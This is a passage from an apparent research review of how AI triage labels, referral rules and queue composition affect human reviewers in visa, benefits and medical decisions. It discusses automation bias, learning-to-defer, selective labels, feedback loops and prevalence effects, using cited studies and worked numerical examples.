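The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of deference to the AI on the low figure from the effect of difficulty. One table suggests that difficulty was a large part of it. The AI's figure in that table was correct, but only someone who knew the finer points of the rules could tell, and just 21% of participants judged it correctly. The others rejected a correct suggestion. People who didn't understand the question both accepted wrong suggestions and rejected right ones.

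This is still a problem for triage. If an officer opens the bank statement, he will probably notice that the summary gets Rosa's salary wrong by a digit, but not that it misapplies the rule on recent deposits. An omission should be even harder to catch, since the summary contains no wrong figure to check. An officer will notice that the motorbike is missing only if he reads the covering letter, which the summary is meant to spare him from doing. Summaries of asylum interviews raise the same concern.

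The effort needed to reject a suggestion also affects how often people reject it. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also changed fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% for the other half). An officer who can accept a label with a click but must write a justification for departing from it would face similar pressure to accept it. Whether that helps or harms decisions depends on how often the label is right.

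Participants who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than enthusiasts did, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Three examples were apparently too few to change how people treated the next seven.

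Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then heard from an adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some cadets read that the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training, and others that it was still being tested.

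The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier nine-country survey, the source of the data for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Wrong advice from the AI led the cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. These are percentages of all the trials analysed, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate how persuasive wrong advice was when people received it. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer because of wrong advice.

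The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was human hardly mattered. The young members of the public responded to neither difference. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may have taught them to calibrate their trust, but say they cannot prove it.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap between the groups is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can do a task have less reason to take advice on it. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in between.

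### Why the results conflict

These studies appear to disagree. A few letters in a triage note were associated with a one-third drop in testing, while professional recruiters largely ignored an AI that did the job better than they did. The admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' experiment hardly responded to a changed score.

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "bias" for different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared responses to a machine's advice with responses to a person's. Kahn and colleagues counted switches to a wrong answer. Gaudeul and colleagues measured how often people took advice that was good on average. None of these measures how a label changes a reviewer's judgment of the same case. A group of officers could be strongly influenced by labels, give equal weight to advice from software and colleagues, and still reject so much good advice that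 a researcher would call them averse to algorithms.

The order of events differs too. The cadets committed themselves to an answer before any advice arrived, so the advice had to dislodge a judgement that already existed. Triage usually works the other way round, with the label on the screen before the reviewer has read anything. Results from the first arrangement probably understate what happens in the second. (Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's output is one of the safeguards that institutions can try.)

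The most important difference is probably whether the reviewer has to look for evidence. The recruiters and bankers had all six attributes in front of them and nothing further to find. An emergency doctor starts with almost nothing and decides what to test for, so a label can affect which evidence the doctor collects before it affects any conclusion. A doctor who weighs everything in the record impartially can still miss the clot if they never ordered the scan.

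Visa and benefits work is closer to the hospital in this respect. Rosa's officer can choose whether to open the bank statements and whether to telephone her employer. Experiments that give people all the facts and record only their final choice would miss any effect a label has on what a reviewer checks. This is a reason to give the hospital study more weight than its design alone would justify, although it is only one study of one diagnosis.

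### Which files are most exposed

Labels should matter most when the file leaves the reviewer unsure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a visa officer reads a file and thinks there is a 50% chance that the applicant is ineligible, or odds of 1 to 1. The file has a red label, and red labels are three times as common among ineligible applicants as among eligible ones. By Bayes' rule, the officer should multiply the odds by three, which gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. For a second applicant whose file left him thinking the chance was only 5%, the same label would raise it to about 14%. If he refuses anyone with more than a 60% chance of being ineligible, the label would lead him to refuse the first applicant, but he would still grant the second a visa.

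This officer has made no mistake so far, because he has treated the label as evidence and given it the right weight. A large label effect on ambiguous files therefore isn't proof of bias.

But the calculation is valid only if the label adds information that isn't in the file, and triage software often works from the same form and bank statements the officer has. Rosa's file was labelled "complex" because of a large deposit and a lack of earlier travel, and her officer can see both. If he marks her down for the deposit and then again for the label, he has counted the deposit twice. An officer who doesn't know what went into the label can't tell whether he is doing this. This is a drawback of keeping triage rules secret from officers, which otherwise looks like a sensible protection.

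Time pressure and low confidence both seem to increase a label's effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in their review of earlier research, report that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on decision aids. Beck and colleagues cite work in which people with less time to decide anchored more on an AI's suggestion. In their own data, participants who spent longer on the task caught more of the AI's errors but also "corrected" more figures that had been right. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may just have been more careful people. The best evidence here on low confidence is the contrast between the cadets and the public, which has the weaknesses already described. It is therefore reasonable to expect larger label effects in an office that allows eight minutes a file than in most of these experiments, but no experiment described here varied both the time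 per file and the label.

A good track record can also make people more likely to defer to a tool. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a thousand correct labels has had little practice at spotting a wrong one, and a half-hour experiment is too short to reproduce that experience.

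The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds accountability to the factors that appear to affect the size of automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people who expect to answer for their decisions over-rely on machines less. Albright's account of Kentucky judges suggests the reverse can happen, since a recommendation gives a decision-maker somebody else to blame. Both could be true if the effect depends on what a reviewer must answer for. An officer has a reason to read the covering letter if he must explain how he weighed the evidence, but if he must explain only why he departed from the label, he has a reason to follow it.

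## What happens when the AI chooses which cases a person sees?

The studies of labels examine cases that have already reached a reviewer. In many systems, most cases never reach a person, or do so only after software has settled the main question. IRCC's visitor-record tool, for example, approves a routine applicant's eligibility before the case reaches a person.

An AI that chooses which cases people see could affect their decisions even if its labels didn't sway anyone. People may judge a case differently once they know that a machine passed it to them. And if the software makes mistakes in cases it doesn't pass on, no reviewer will correct them.

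### How a case reaches a person

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to estimate the probability that each claimant is eligible. The agency pays claims that score above 0.95 and rejects those below 0.05, and no caseworker reads either kind. A claim that scores 0.60 goes to a caseworker to decide.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, write this kind of rule with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. If m(x) is the model's score for case x and h(x) is the person's judgement, then:

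refer(x) = 1 if θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂, and 0 otherwise

decision(x) = h(x) if refer(x) = 1, and the model's own answer otherwise

At the invented agency, θ₁ is 0.05 and θ₂ is 0.95. A visa tool that can approve but never refuse would have θ₁ at 0, so every application up to the upper threshold would go to an officer.

Bondi and colleagues set their thresholds by testing many pairs on old cases with known answers and choosing the pair that would have produced the most correct decisions without exceeding a limit on referrals. The cases were photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. The chosen rule refers 1% of the photographs to a person, which they estimate would cut a month's human checking from 302 hours to at most three.

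A model's doubt is not always a good reason to call in a person, though. A scan may be so blurred that a radiologist would do no better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) therefore proposed "learning to defer", in which the software tries to predict whether it or the person will do better on each case. In its simplest form, the software refers case x when:

P(person is wrong on x) < P(model is wrong on x)

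An AI that takes human error into account might keep a case it is only 60% sure about if people get such cases right only half the time. It needs examples of people's decisions to learn where they go wrong. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system from samples of an expert's decisions.

Those samples usually come from people who worked without the AI. Any forecast based on them assumes that a person judges a referred case exactly as they would have judged it alone. If the software refers a share r of all cases, the forecast is:

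overall accuracy = (1 − r) × model's accuracy on the cases it keeps + r × person's accuracy on the cases it refers

Suppose an agency's software decides 80% of claims, gets 95% of those right, and refers the rest to caseworkers. Old records suggest that caseworkers get 80% of such claims right, so the agency forecasts an overall accuracy of 92%. If caseworkers get only 70% right once the claims arrive as referrals, overall accuracy is 90%, and the agency makes a quarter more mistakes than it planned for (10% of claims instead of 8%).

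Some research still treats human reviewers' judgements as ground truth. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) does this to work out which aspects of a scientific paper an AI should leave to reviewers. The assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but the method can't account for reviewers whose judgement changes because of what the AI sent them.

Referral also gives people an unusual selection of cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard referral methods to chest X-rays. About 3% of the scans in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred a tenth of all scans, they referred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A hospital might well want this, since it sends rare and dangerous cases to a doctor. But people's accuracy can depend on the mix of cases they see, so a doctor's accuracy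 on the usual mix of scans may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the referred ones.

### Do people judge referred cases as they would alone?

Bondi and colleagues tested this by asking 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal, which was sometimes just a speck on the horizon. The participants did not know that the AI had referred all 80 photographs. Each photograph came with a note that the AI had referred it, the AI's prediction, both, or neither.

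Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the note about the referral, and 58.4% of the time when they saw neither the note nor the AI's prediction. Seeing the prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The harm came from photographs that the AI had misjudged, where showing only its prediction cut accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. On photographs that the AI had judged correctly, doing so raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. Bondi and colleagues think the gain was smaller because people mostly agreed with the AI already when it was right, so its prediction changed fewer answers. The prediction also had more influence on people who were unsure of their answer, as one would expect if labels matter most in ambiguous cases.

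So the usual assumption did not hold, although knowing about the referral helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants inferred that the referred photographs were difficult and concentrated harder on them. But every participant saw all four kinds of message, so someone who had just read that the AI had referred one photograph may have assumed that the next, which had no message, was easy. Part of the 3.5-point difference could come from participants taking less care over photographs without a message.

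Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Human-AI Collaboration* by using separate groups. Their 196 participants identified everyday objects in distorted pictures. The group that knew an AI had referred the pictures got 84.5% right. A second group received referred pictures without knowing it and got 83.7% right, which is not a significant difference. A third group received pictures chosen at random from the whole set and got 67.1% right.

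The improvement in the last figure came from easier pictures, not from referral making people better at the task. The second and third groups had the same instructions, and only their pictures differed. The AI had learned which pictures people tend to get right and passed those on. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to participants' greater confidence in their own ability, but they measured that confidence after the task, when easier pictures could already have raised it.

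The combined system still did better than either party alone, reaching 80.0% against 75.8% for the AI and 67.1% for people. This is a good argument for referral when the software accounts for what people are good at. The experiment also supports the assumption that people judge referred cases as they would any others, but with only about 65 people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Bondi and colleagues found.

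Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a more worrying pattern among 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient can have any combination of them. Each cause has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions for each patient.

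The clinicians first treated three patients unaided and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each cause. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to see every score. For the others, the message that the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong scores. It also replaced a few correct ones, because no real system would hide only its mistakes. For the causes on which the AI's score was wrong or withheld, the results were:

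| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level but did not reduce missed ones. The difference between 55% and 62% accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy might approve the system even though clinicians would miss 11 more of every 100 needed treatments.

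If the AI rates pneumonia as likely and refers the question of heart failure to the clinician, she may treat the pneumonia and take the missing heart failure score as a sign that the patient doesn't have heart failure. Clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the referral message didn't mean the condition was absent, but Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some read it that way anyway. They also suggest that causes with a visible score come to mind more easily.

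Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in practice, and by only 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the two groups formally.

A weakness of this experiment is that every clinician did the unaided cases first. If clinicians grew tired or became less willing to treat as the survey went on, missed treatments would have increased whatever the AI displayed. Missed treatments did increase, by almost the same amount in both groups. The finding on unneeded treatments is more secure because it also appears in the comparison between the two randomly chosen groups.

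### Why the results differ

Bondi and colleagues' AI referred the whole question, so participants who saw only the note had no other AI output to rely on. The clinicians received a partial answer, and the scores they saw may have distracted them from the causes without scores. The tasks also differed, because the participants who looked at photographs had one hard yes-or-no question, which extra concentration could help them answer. Bondi and colleagues also did not report missed animals separately from false sightings, so a shift between kinds of error like the one among the clinicians could have gone unnoticed.

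Visa work often resembles the hospital cases, since an application involves several questions. A tool might confirm Rosa's identity and employment but refer the question of her bank balance to the officer. He might examine the deposit closely because the tool could not resolve it, or only glance at it because everything else was in order. It is difficult to predict his response from experiments on photographs and lungs.

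Both experiments were simulations with no real patient or animal at stake. More importantly, the researchers used the correct answers to choose what to refer or hide. Bondi and colleagues selected photographs so that the AI was right about exactly half of them, and Jabbour and colleagues used confirmed diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A system in real use doesn't have these answers, so its referrals will be less accurate. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

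### Mistakes that never reach the queue

Suppose the benefits agency handles 10,000 claims in a month, and its software drafts the wrong decision on 500 of them. The triage rule flags 1,000 claims for caseworkers, including 350 of those 500. The caseworkers correct 90% of the 350 wrong decisions, and the agency issues all the other decisions as drafted.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
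| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 315 | 0 | 315 |
| Share corrected | 90% | 0% | 63% |

An auditor who rechecked only the flagged claims would find review 90% effective. The whole process corrects only 63% of the mistakes, because the two stages multiply:

share of mistakes flagged × share of those corrected = 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

Even perfect caseworkers could not take the agency past 70%. Retraining them after a scandal would address the 35 mistakes they let through but not the 150 they never saw.

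A fall in the caseworkers' success rate isn't necessarily bad either. If the agency widened its rule to flag 450 of the mistakes, and the caseworkers, now busier, corrected only 70% of those, it would still correct 63% of all the mistakes.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a real example of software that flags remote job postings. Of the postings it flagged, 95% were remote, but it missed 55% of all remote postings.

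The same paper explains why such misses are easy to overlook. The flagged group is small, and reading a sample of it quickly reveals the rate of false alarms. Misses are scattered through a much larger group. At the invented agency, one unflagged claim in 60 is wrong, so someone who read a random 300 would expect to find about five mistakes. With a count that low, the unflagged claims could plausibly contain between 50 and 350 mistakes in total, and the process could be correcting from 45% to 79% of all mistakes.

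### One rule, very different workloads

Technical settings that look unrelated to review can also affect how many mistakes reach a person. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight configurations. These differed in such things as whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason step by step. The configurations matched human coders' earlier sorting of the same questions about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time.

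British government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, so Yorke applied a simple rule of that kind, flagging every answer with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers in one configuration and 41.0% in another. A manager who compared the configurations on accuracy alone would not have known that one needed over forty times as much review as the other.

In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers and was fairly good at finding doubtful ones. Accuracy was 83.6% among the answers it did not flag, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, compared with 68.5% overall. These figures imply that reviewers would not have seen about a third of the mistakes in the default configuration, and about 98% of them with step-by-step reasoning.

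The second result may reflect how Yorke extracted the score rather than the model's real confidence. Yorke took the score from a single point in the model's output, and when the model reasons first, that point may come before the final answer. So the finding does not establish that reasoning makes models overconfident. It is still a useful warning, because an agency could extract scores the same way and notice only that its queue was short.

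Referring only the questions on which the configurations disagree to a person would not be enough either. All eight configurations gave the same answer to 191 questions for which the human coders had chosen a different topic. Some of those questions fit more than one topic, so the human coders were not necessarily right, but agreement among configurations of one model is weak evidence that their answer is correct.

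Yorke did not test what reviewers would do with the flagged answers, so it is unknown how many of the mistakes they would have corrected. The figures describe only the queue the reviewers would have received, for one task and one model.

### Why the agency's own records don't help

The agency usually can't find the 150 missed mistakes in its own files because of the selective labels problem, which also left Allegheny County knowing little about the families it screened out. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions as their example.

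*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) puts the problem in one line:

Y = Z × Y*

At the agency, Y* is the truth about a claim (1 if the draft decision was wrong, 0 if it was right), Z is 1 if a caseworker examined the claim and 0 if nobody did, and Y is what the database records. When Z is 0, Y is also 0, even if the draft decision was wrong, so the 150 missed mistakes look the same in the database as the 8,850 correct decisions.

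Outcomes are available for only one of the two kinds of disagreement between the AI and the human. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer accepted someone the AI would have refused, the company could check the AI's prediction against the repayment record. But when the officer refused someone the AI would have accepted, there was no loan and so no record. If officers refused 300 applicants and the AI would have accepted 120 of them, anywhere from none to all of those 120 might have defaulted.

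An agency that uses AI triage can gather evidence for shrinking its review queue much more easily than evidence for enlarging it. Caseworkers review the flagged claims, so the agency can learn which flags were unnecessary. It has no comparable findings on unflagged claims that should have been flagged. Managers who conscientiously follow the available evidence could therefore keep raising the threshold for review, even though nobody decided to accept more mistakes.

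D'Amour discusses a partial solution: a randomised trial of two groups of officers with different standards. The more lenient officers will lend to some people whom the stricter ones would have refused, and those borrowers' repayment records supply some of the missing data. The trial provides no repayment data on applicants whom both groups would refuse.

Statisticians can also use reviewed cases to represent similar unreviewed ones. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a working system for triaging online content by quality, weights each checked item by the inverse of its chance of being checked, so an item with a one-in-fifty chance counts as fifty items.

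This fails for kinds of cases that have no chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such cases are common, because people consistently handle some cases in a way that leaves the true answer unknown. A strict referral threshold creates them by design. The agency's software pays every claim that scores 0.97, so caseworkers never examine these claims, and claims that score 0.90 may not resemble them. To learn about claims that score 0.97, the agency would have to make exceptions to its rule, for instance by auditing some at random.

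Complaints and appeals supply some of the missing answers, but mostly about claims the software wrongly rejected, because claimants it wrongly paid have little reason to complain.

### How the gap can widen

The missing answers can do more damage if the agency trains its next model on what its reviewers found. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how this could happen with police patrols. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, choosing at random with odds set by how much crime earlier visits have discovered in each area.

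They represent this with an urn of coloured balls, red for crimes discovered in area A and black for crimes discovered in area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, he or she adds another ball of the same colour. An area that gets more visits therefore gains more balls, which make further visits more likely.

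If the areas have equal crime rates, the visits may not settle at an even split, because the long-run split depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck in the early draws. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits going to B eventually approaches 100%, although a split in proportion to crime would give it only 52%. Ensign and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation of a commercial policing system, based on drug crime in Oakland, in which the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

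Visa triage could behave similarly. If an office checks most closely for forged papers among applicants from the country where it found the most forgeries last year, it will probably find the most there again, and its records will seem to justify the closer checks.

Independent evidence weakens the loop. Residents report some crimes wherever the officer is, and Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of adding these reports to the data. With the same crime rates of 10% and 11%, area A should get 47.6% of the visits. The formula gives it 46.4% if the reports carry half of the total weight, 37.6% if they carry a tenth, and only 9% if they carry a hundredth. So a fairly modest amount of independent evidence prevents most of the distortion in this example, though Ensign and colleagues show that reports alone cannot remove it completely.

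The model is deliberately simple. Its worst error, which a competent analyst could avoid, is that it adds up discoveries without dividing them by the number of visits. Dividing would show that an area with 11 crimes in 100 visits is much like one with 1 crime in 10. Ensign and colleagues show that adjusting the data before they reach the software stops the runaway effect, so a feedback loop is a risk of careless retraining rather than an inevitable result of triage.

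But that correction requires at least a few visits to both areas. The invented agency reviews none of the 9,000 claims outside its queue, so it cannot calculate a rate for them. If it treats those claims as correct when it trains its next model, the model will learn that claims like the 150 mistakes are safe to leave alone.

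## How do the mix, order and pace of a queue change decisions?

Triage could influence visa officers through the queue even if their office hid every label from them. An officer knows how often he sees a forged payslip, which file he has just refused and how many minutes he has for the next one. Triage affects all three because it determines which files share a queue, when they arrive and who works on them.

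Most research on how a queue's mix, order and pace change decisions comes from laboratories, cancer screening, asylum courts and a patent office, where no AI had sorted the queues. Studies of AI-sorted queues come mainly from radiology and have mostly measured speed.

### How the mix changes the best cut-off

Signal detection theory describes how people decide when the evidence is uncertain. It separates sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime"), which is how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, or cut-off, which is how much evidence they require before they act.

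Imagine that a visa officer privately gives every file a suspicion score. Eligible applicants score 0 on average and ineligible ones score 2, and both groups spread around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is d′, so here d′ = 2. The curves overlap, since some honest people have odd bank statements and some dishonest people have tidy ones, and any cut-off will therefore produce mistakes. If wrongly refusing someone is exactly as bad as wrongly granting a visa, the cut-off c that produces the fewest mistakes is:

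c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

Here p is the share of ineligible applicants in the queue and ln is the natural logarithm. An applicant who scores exactly c is as likely to be ineligible as eligible. When half the queue is ineligible, the second term is zero and c is 1. When 5% is ineligible, (1 − p)/p is 19 and c rises to 2.47.

| | Half the queue is ineligible | 5% of the queue is ineligible |
|---|---|---|
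| Best cut-off | 1.00 | 2.47 |
| Ineligible applicants refused | 84% | 32% |
| Eligible applicants refused | 16% | 0.7% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 files | 159 | 40 |

Suppose Rosa's unexplained deposit gives her a score of 1.5. An officer working the first queue would refuse her a visa and an officer working the second would grant it, although her papers are the same and neither officer has seen a label.

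Both officers are acting rationally if they know the mix. An applicant with a score of 1.5 has a 73% chance of being ineligible in the first queue and a 13% chance in the second. An officer who kept the cut-off of 1 after moving to the second queue would make 159 mistakes per 1,000 files instead of 40, and nearly all of the 159 would be refusals of eligible people.

The higher cut-off does harm when misses are worse than false alarms, as they might be in cancer screening or child protection. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off for the 5% queue is 1.32, which catches 75% of the ineligible applicants. A reviewer who stayed at 2.47 would miss 34 of the 50 ineligible applicants instead of 12.

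Reviewers also make worse decisions when they are wrong about the share of ineligible applicants in their queue. Suppose a change to the triage rules raises that share from 5% to 20% and nobody tells the officer. If he keeps his old cut-off, he would let through 136 ineligible applicants in every 1,000 files, compared with 76 at the best cut-off for the new mix.

As with labels, the officer should avoid counting the same evidence twice. Rosa's deposit put her in the queue, so the officer shouldn't hold both the deposit and the queue against her.

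### Rare targets are easier to miss

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in visual search in 2005. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

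Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

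The two settings differed in more than the mix. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real, which would have made the effect smaller. But a false alarm in a laboratory doesn't lead to a biopsy for a healthy woman, so the readers were freer to call cases suspicious there, whatever the mix. They did raise more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%), though this difference could be due to chance.

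### Rare things can also seem common

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. Some students saw fewer blue dots after the first 200, and they began to call purple dots blue. In another experiment, participants judged whether 240 proposed studies should be allowed. Participants rejected more of the ambiguous proposals when unethical ones became rare.

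The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they paid participants to keep their idea of blue constant. An officer whose queue contains mostly honest applicants might similarly start refusing people over small irregularities. This would increase false alarms, whereas the prevalence effect increases misses.

Wolfe and Levari then worked together on the contradiction in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 51 people judged blue and purple dots twice, once with feedback on whether each answer was right and once without. When the share of blue dots fell from half to a tenth, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more dots blue when they didn't. Their d′ hardly changed in either condition, so the shift was mainly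 in their cut-off for calling a dot blue.

Lyu and colleagues think that people who get feedback become more cautious because they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. They think people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and start answering "blue" more often.

Most reviewers of triaged cases get partial or delayed feedback. A visa officer, for example, may hear about some wrong refusals through appeals but seldom learns about wrong grants. Lyu and colleagues did not test this kind of feedback. They cite a study in which fingerprint examiners showed the prevalence effect with feedback but neither effect without it. So there is good reason to expect a change in the mix to affect many reviewers, but it is hard to predict whether they would become stricter or more lenient.

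Some misses have little to do with the cut-off. When targets were rare, Lyu's participants with feedback answered faster and missed even some of the most obvious ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared people searching for rare and common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If that is also true of office work, part of the harm in a low-risk queue comes from inattention, which isn't a rational response to the mix of cases.

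Telling reviewers that misses are serious may only partly help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

### What is known about AI-sorted scans

The closest evidence on AI triage is *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish study in which three breast radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women for further tests. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61% and 2%.

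Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised how common cancer was on their list and unconsciously lowered their cut-off. They expect readers to do the reverse when AI sends them a list of low-risk scans, recalling fewer healthy women but missing more cancers.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the mix. These recall rates imply a d′ of about 2.4 for the original readers and 1.3 for the study's readers, so the study's readers were also worse at telling the two groups apart. A change in cut-off alone would not have changed d′. The most likely reason is that the original readers were different people and could look up biopsy history and reported symptoms, which the study's readers could not. The researchers also assembled the list artificially, making cancer far more common than it would be on most high-risk lists.

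In a second session, the same readers also saw a commercial AI's assessment of each mammogram. The threshold for the AI's scores was set to match radiologists in ordinary screening. The readers' recall rates moved back towards that standard, to 75% of women with cancer and 14% of healthy women. An AI label can offset some of the effect of the case mix, but here it also led the readers to miss cancers they had found without it.

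Hospitals use AI-sorted worklists, but studies of them mostly measure how long patients wait. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes one that moved suspected brain bleeds up the list without the radiologists' knowledge. The median time to a report on the non-urgent scans it flagged fell from 512 minutes to 19. Reordering cases this way, without a visible label, would also be a good way to test whether sorting alone affects accuracy.

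*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* followed eight radiologists reporting chest X-rays and also focused on reporting efficiency. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) uses a queueing model that assumes radiologists take the same time over each scan with or without AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues criticise a similar simplification in simulations of mammogram triage, which reuse decisions that radiologists made before the scans were sorted.

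### The case that came before

After three heads in a row, many people expect tails, although the odds are still even. This mistake is called the gambler's fallacy. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found signs of it among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, who all tended to decide a case the opposite way from the one before for reasons unrelated to the merits.

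*The Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), a summary of the paper by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued it, reports that asylum judges were 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike straight after calling one. The researchers could compare the umpires' calls with tracking data on 1.5 million pitches.

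The largest effect was among loan officers in India, who reviewed old applications for the study. When they earned a reward for each approval regardless of the loan's outcome, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. The effect was much smaller when their pay depended more on accuracy, which suggests that people can resist the habit if they have a reason to.

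Chen and colleagues found stronger reversals after longer runs of the same decision, when cases were similar or close together in time, and among less experienced decision-makers. Triage that groups files by type brings similar cases together and probably produces longer runs, as would grouping plaintiffs by injury in a mass tort. Such triage could therefore strengthen the effect, but the three sets of decision-makers in this research were not working through AI-sorted queues.

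The effect on a whole queue would probably be small. If the asylum figure applied unchanged to visa officers, the effect would raise the refusal rate by about two percentage points more in a queue where 95% get visas than in one where 30% do, because more files would follow a grant. The true difference might be even smaller, since an officer who expects a long run of grants has little reason to break it.

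Chen and colleagues also cannot completely rule out another explanation, in which a case looks weaker because the one before it was strong. Under either explanation, an applicant's chances depend slightly on the previous applicant's case. For Rosa, whose application sits between two with forged payslips, the order and the mix may have opposite effects. A queue full of forgeries gives the officer a reason to suspect her, but having just refused somebody makes him a little more likely to grant her visa.

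### Long sessions and rearranged queues

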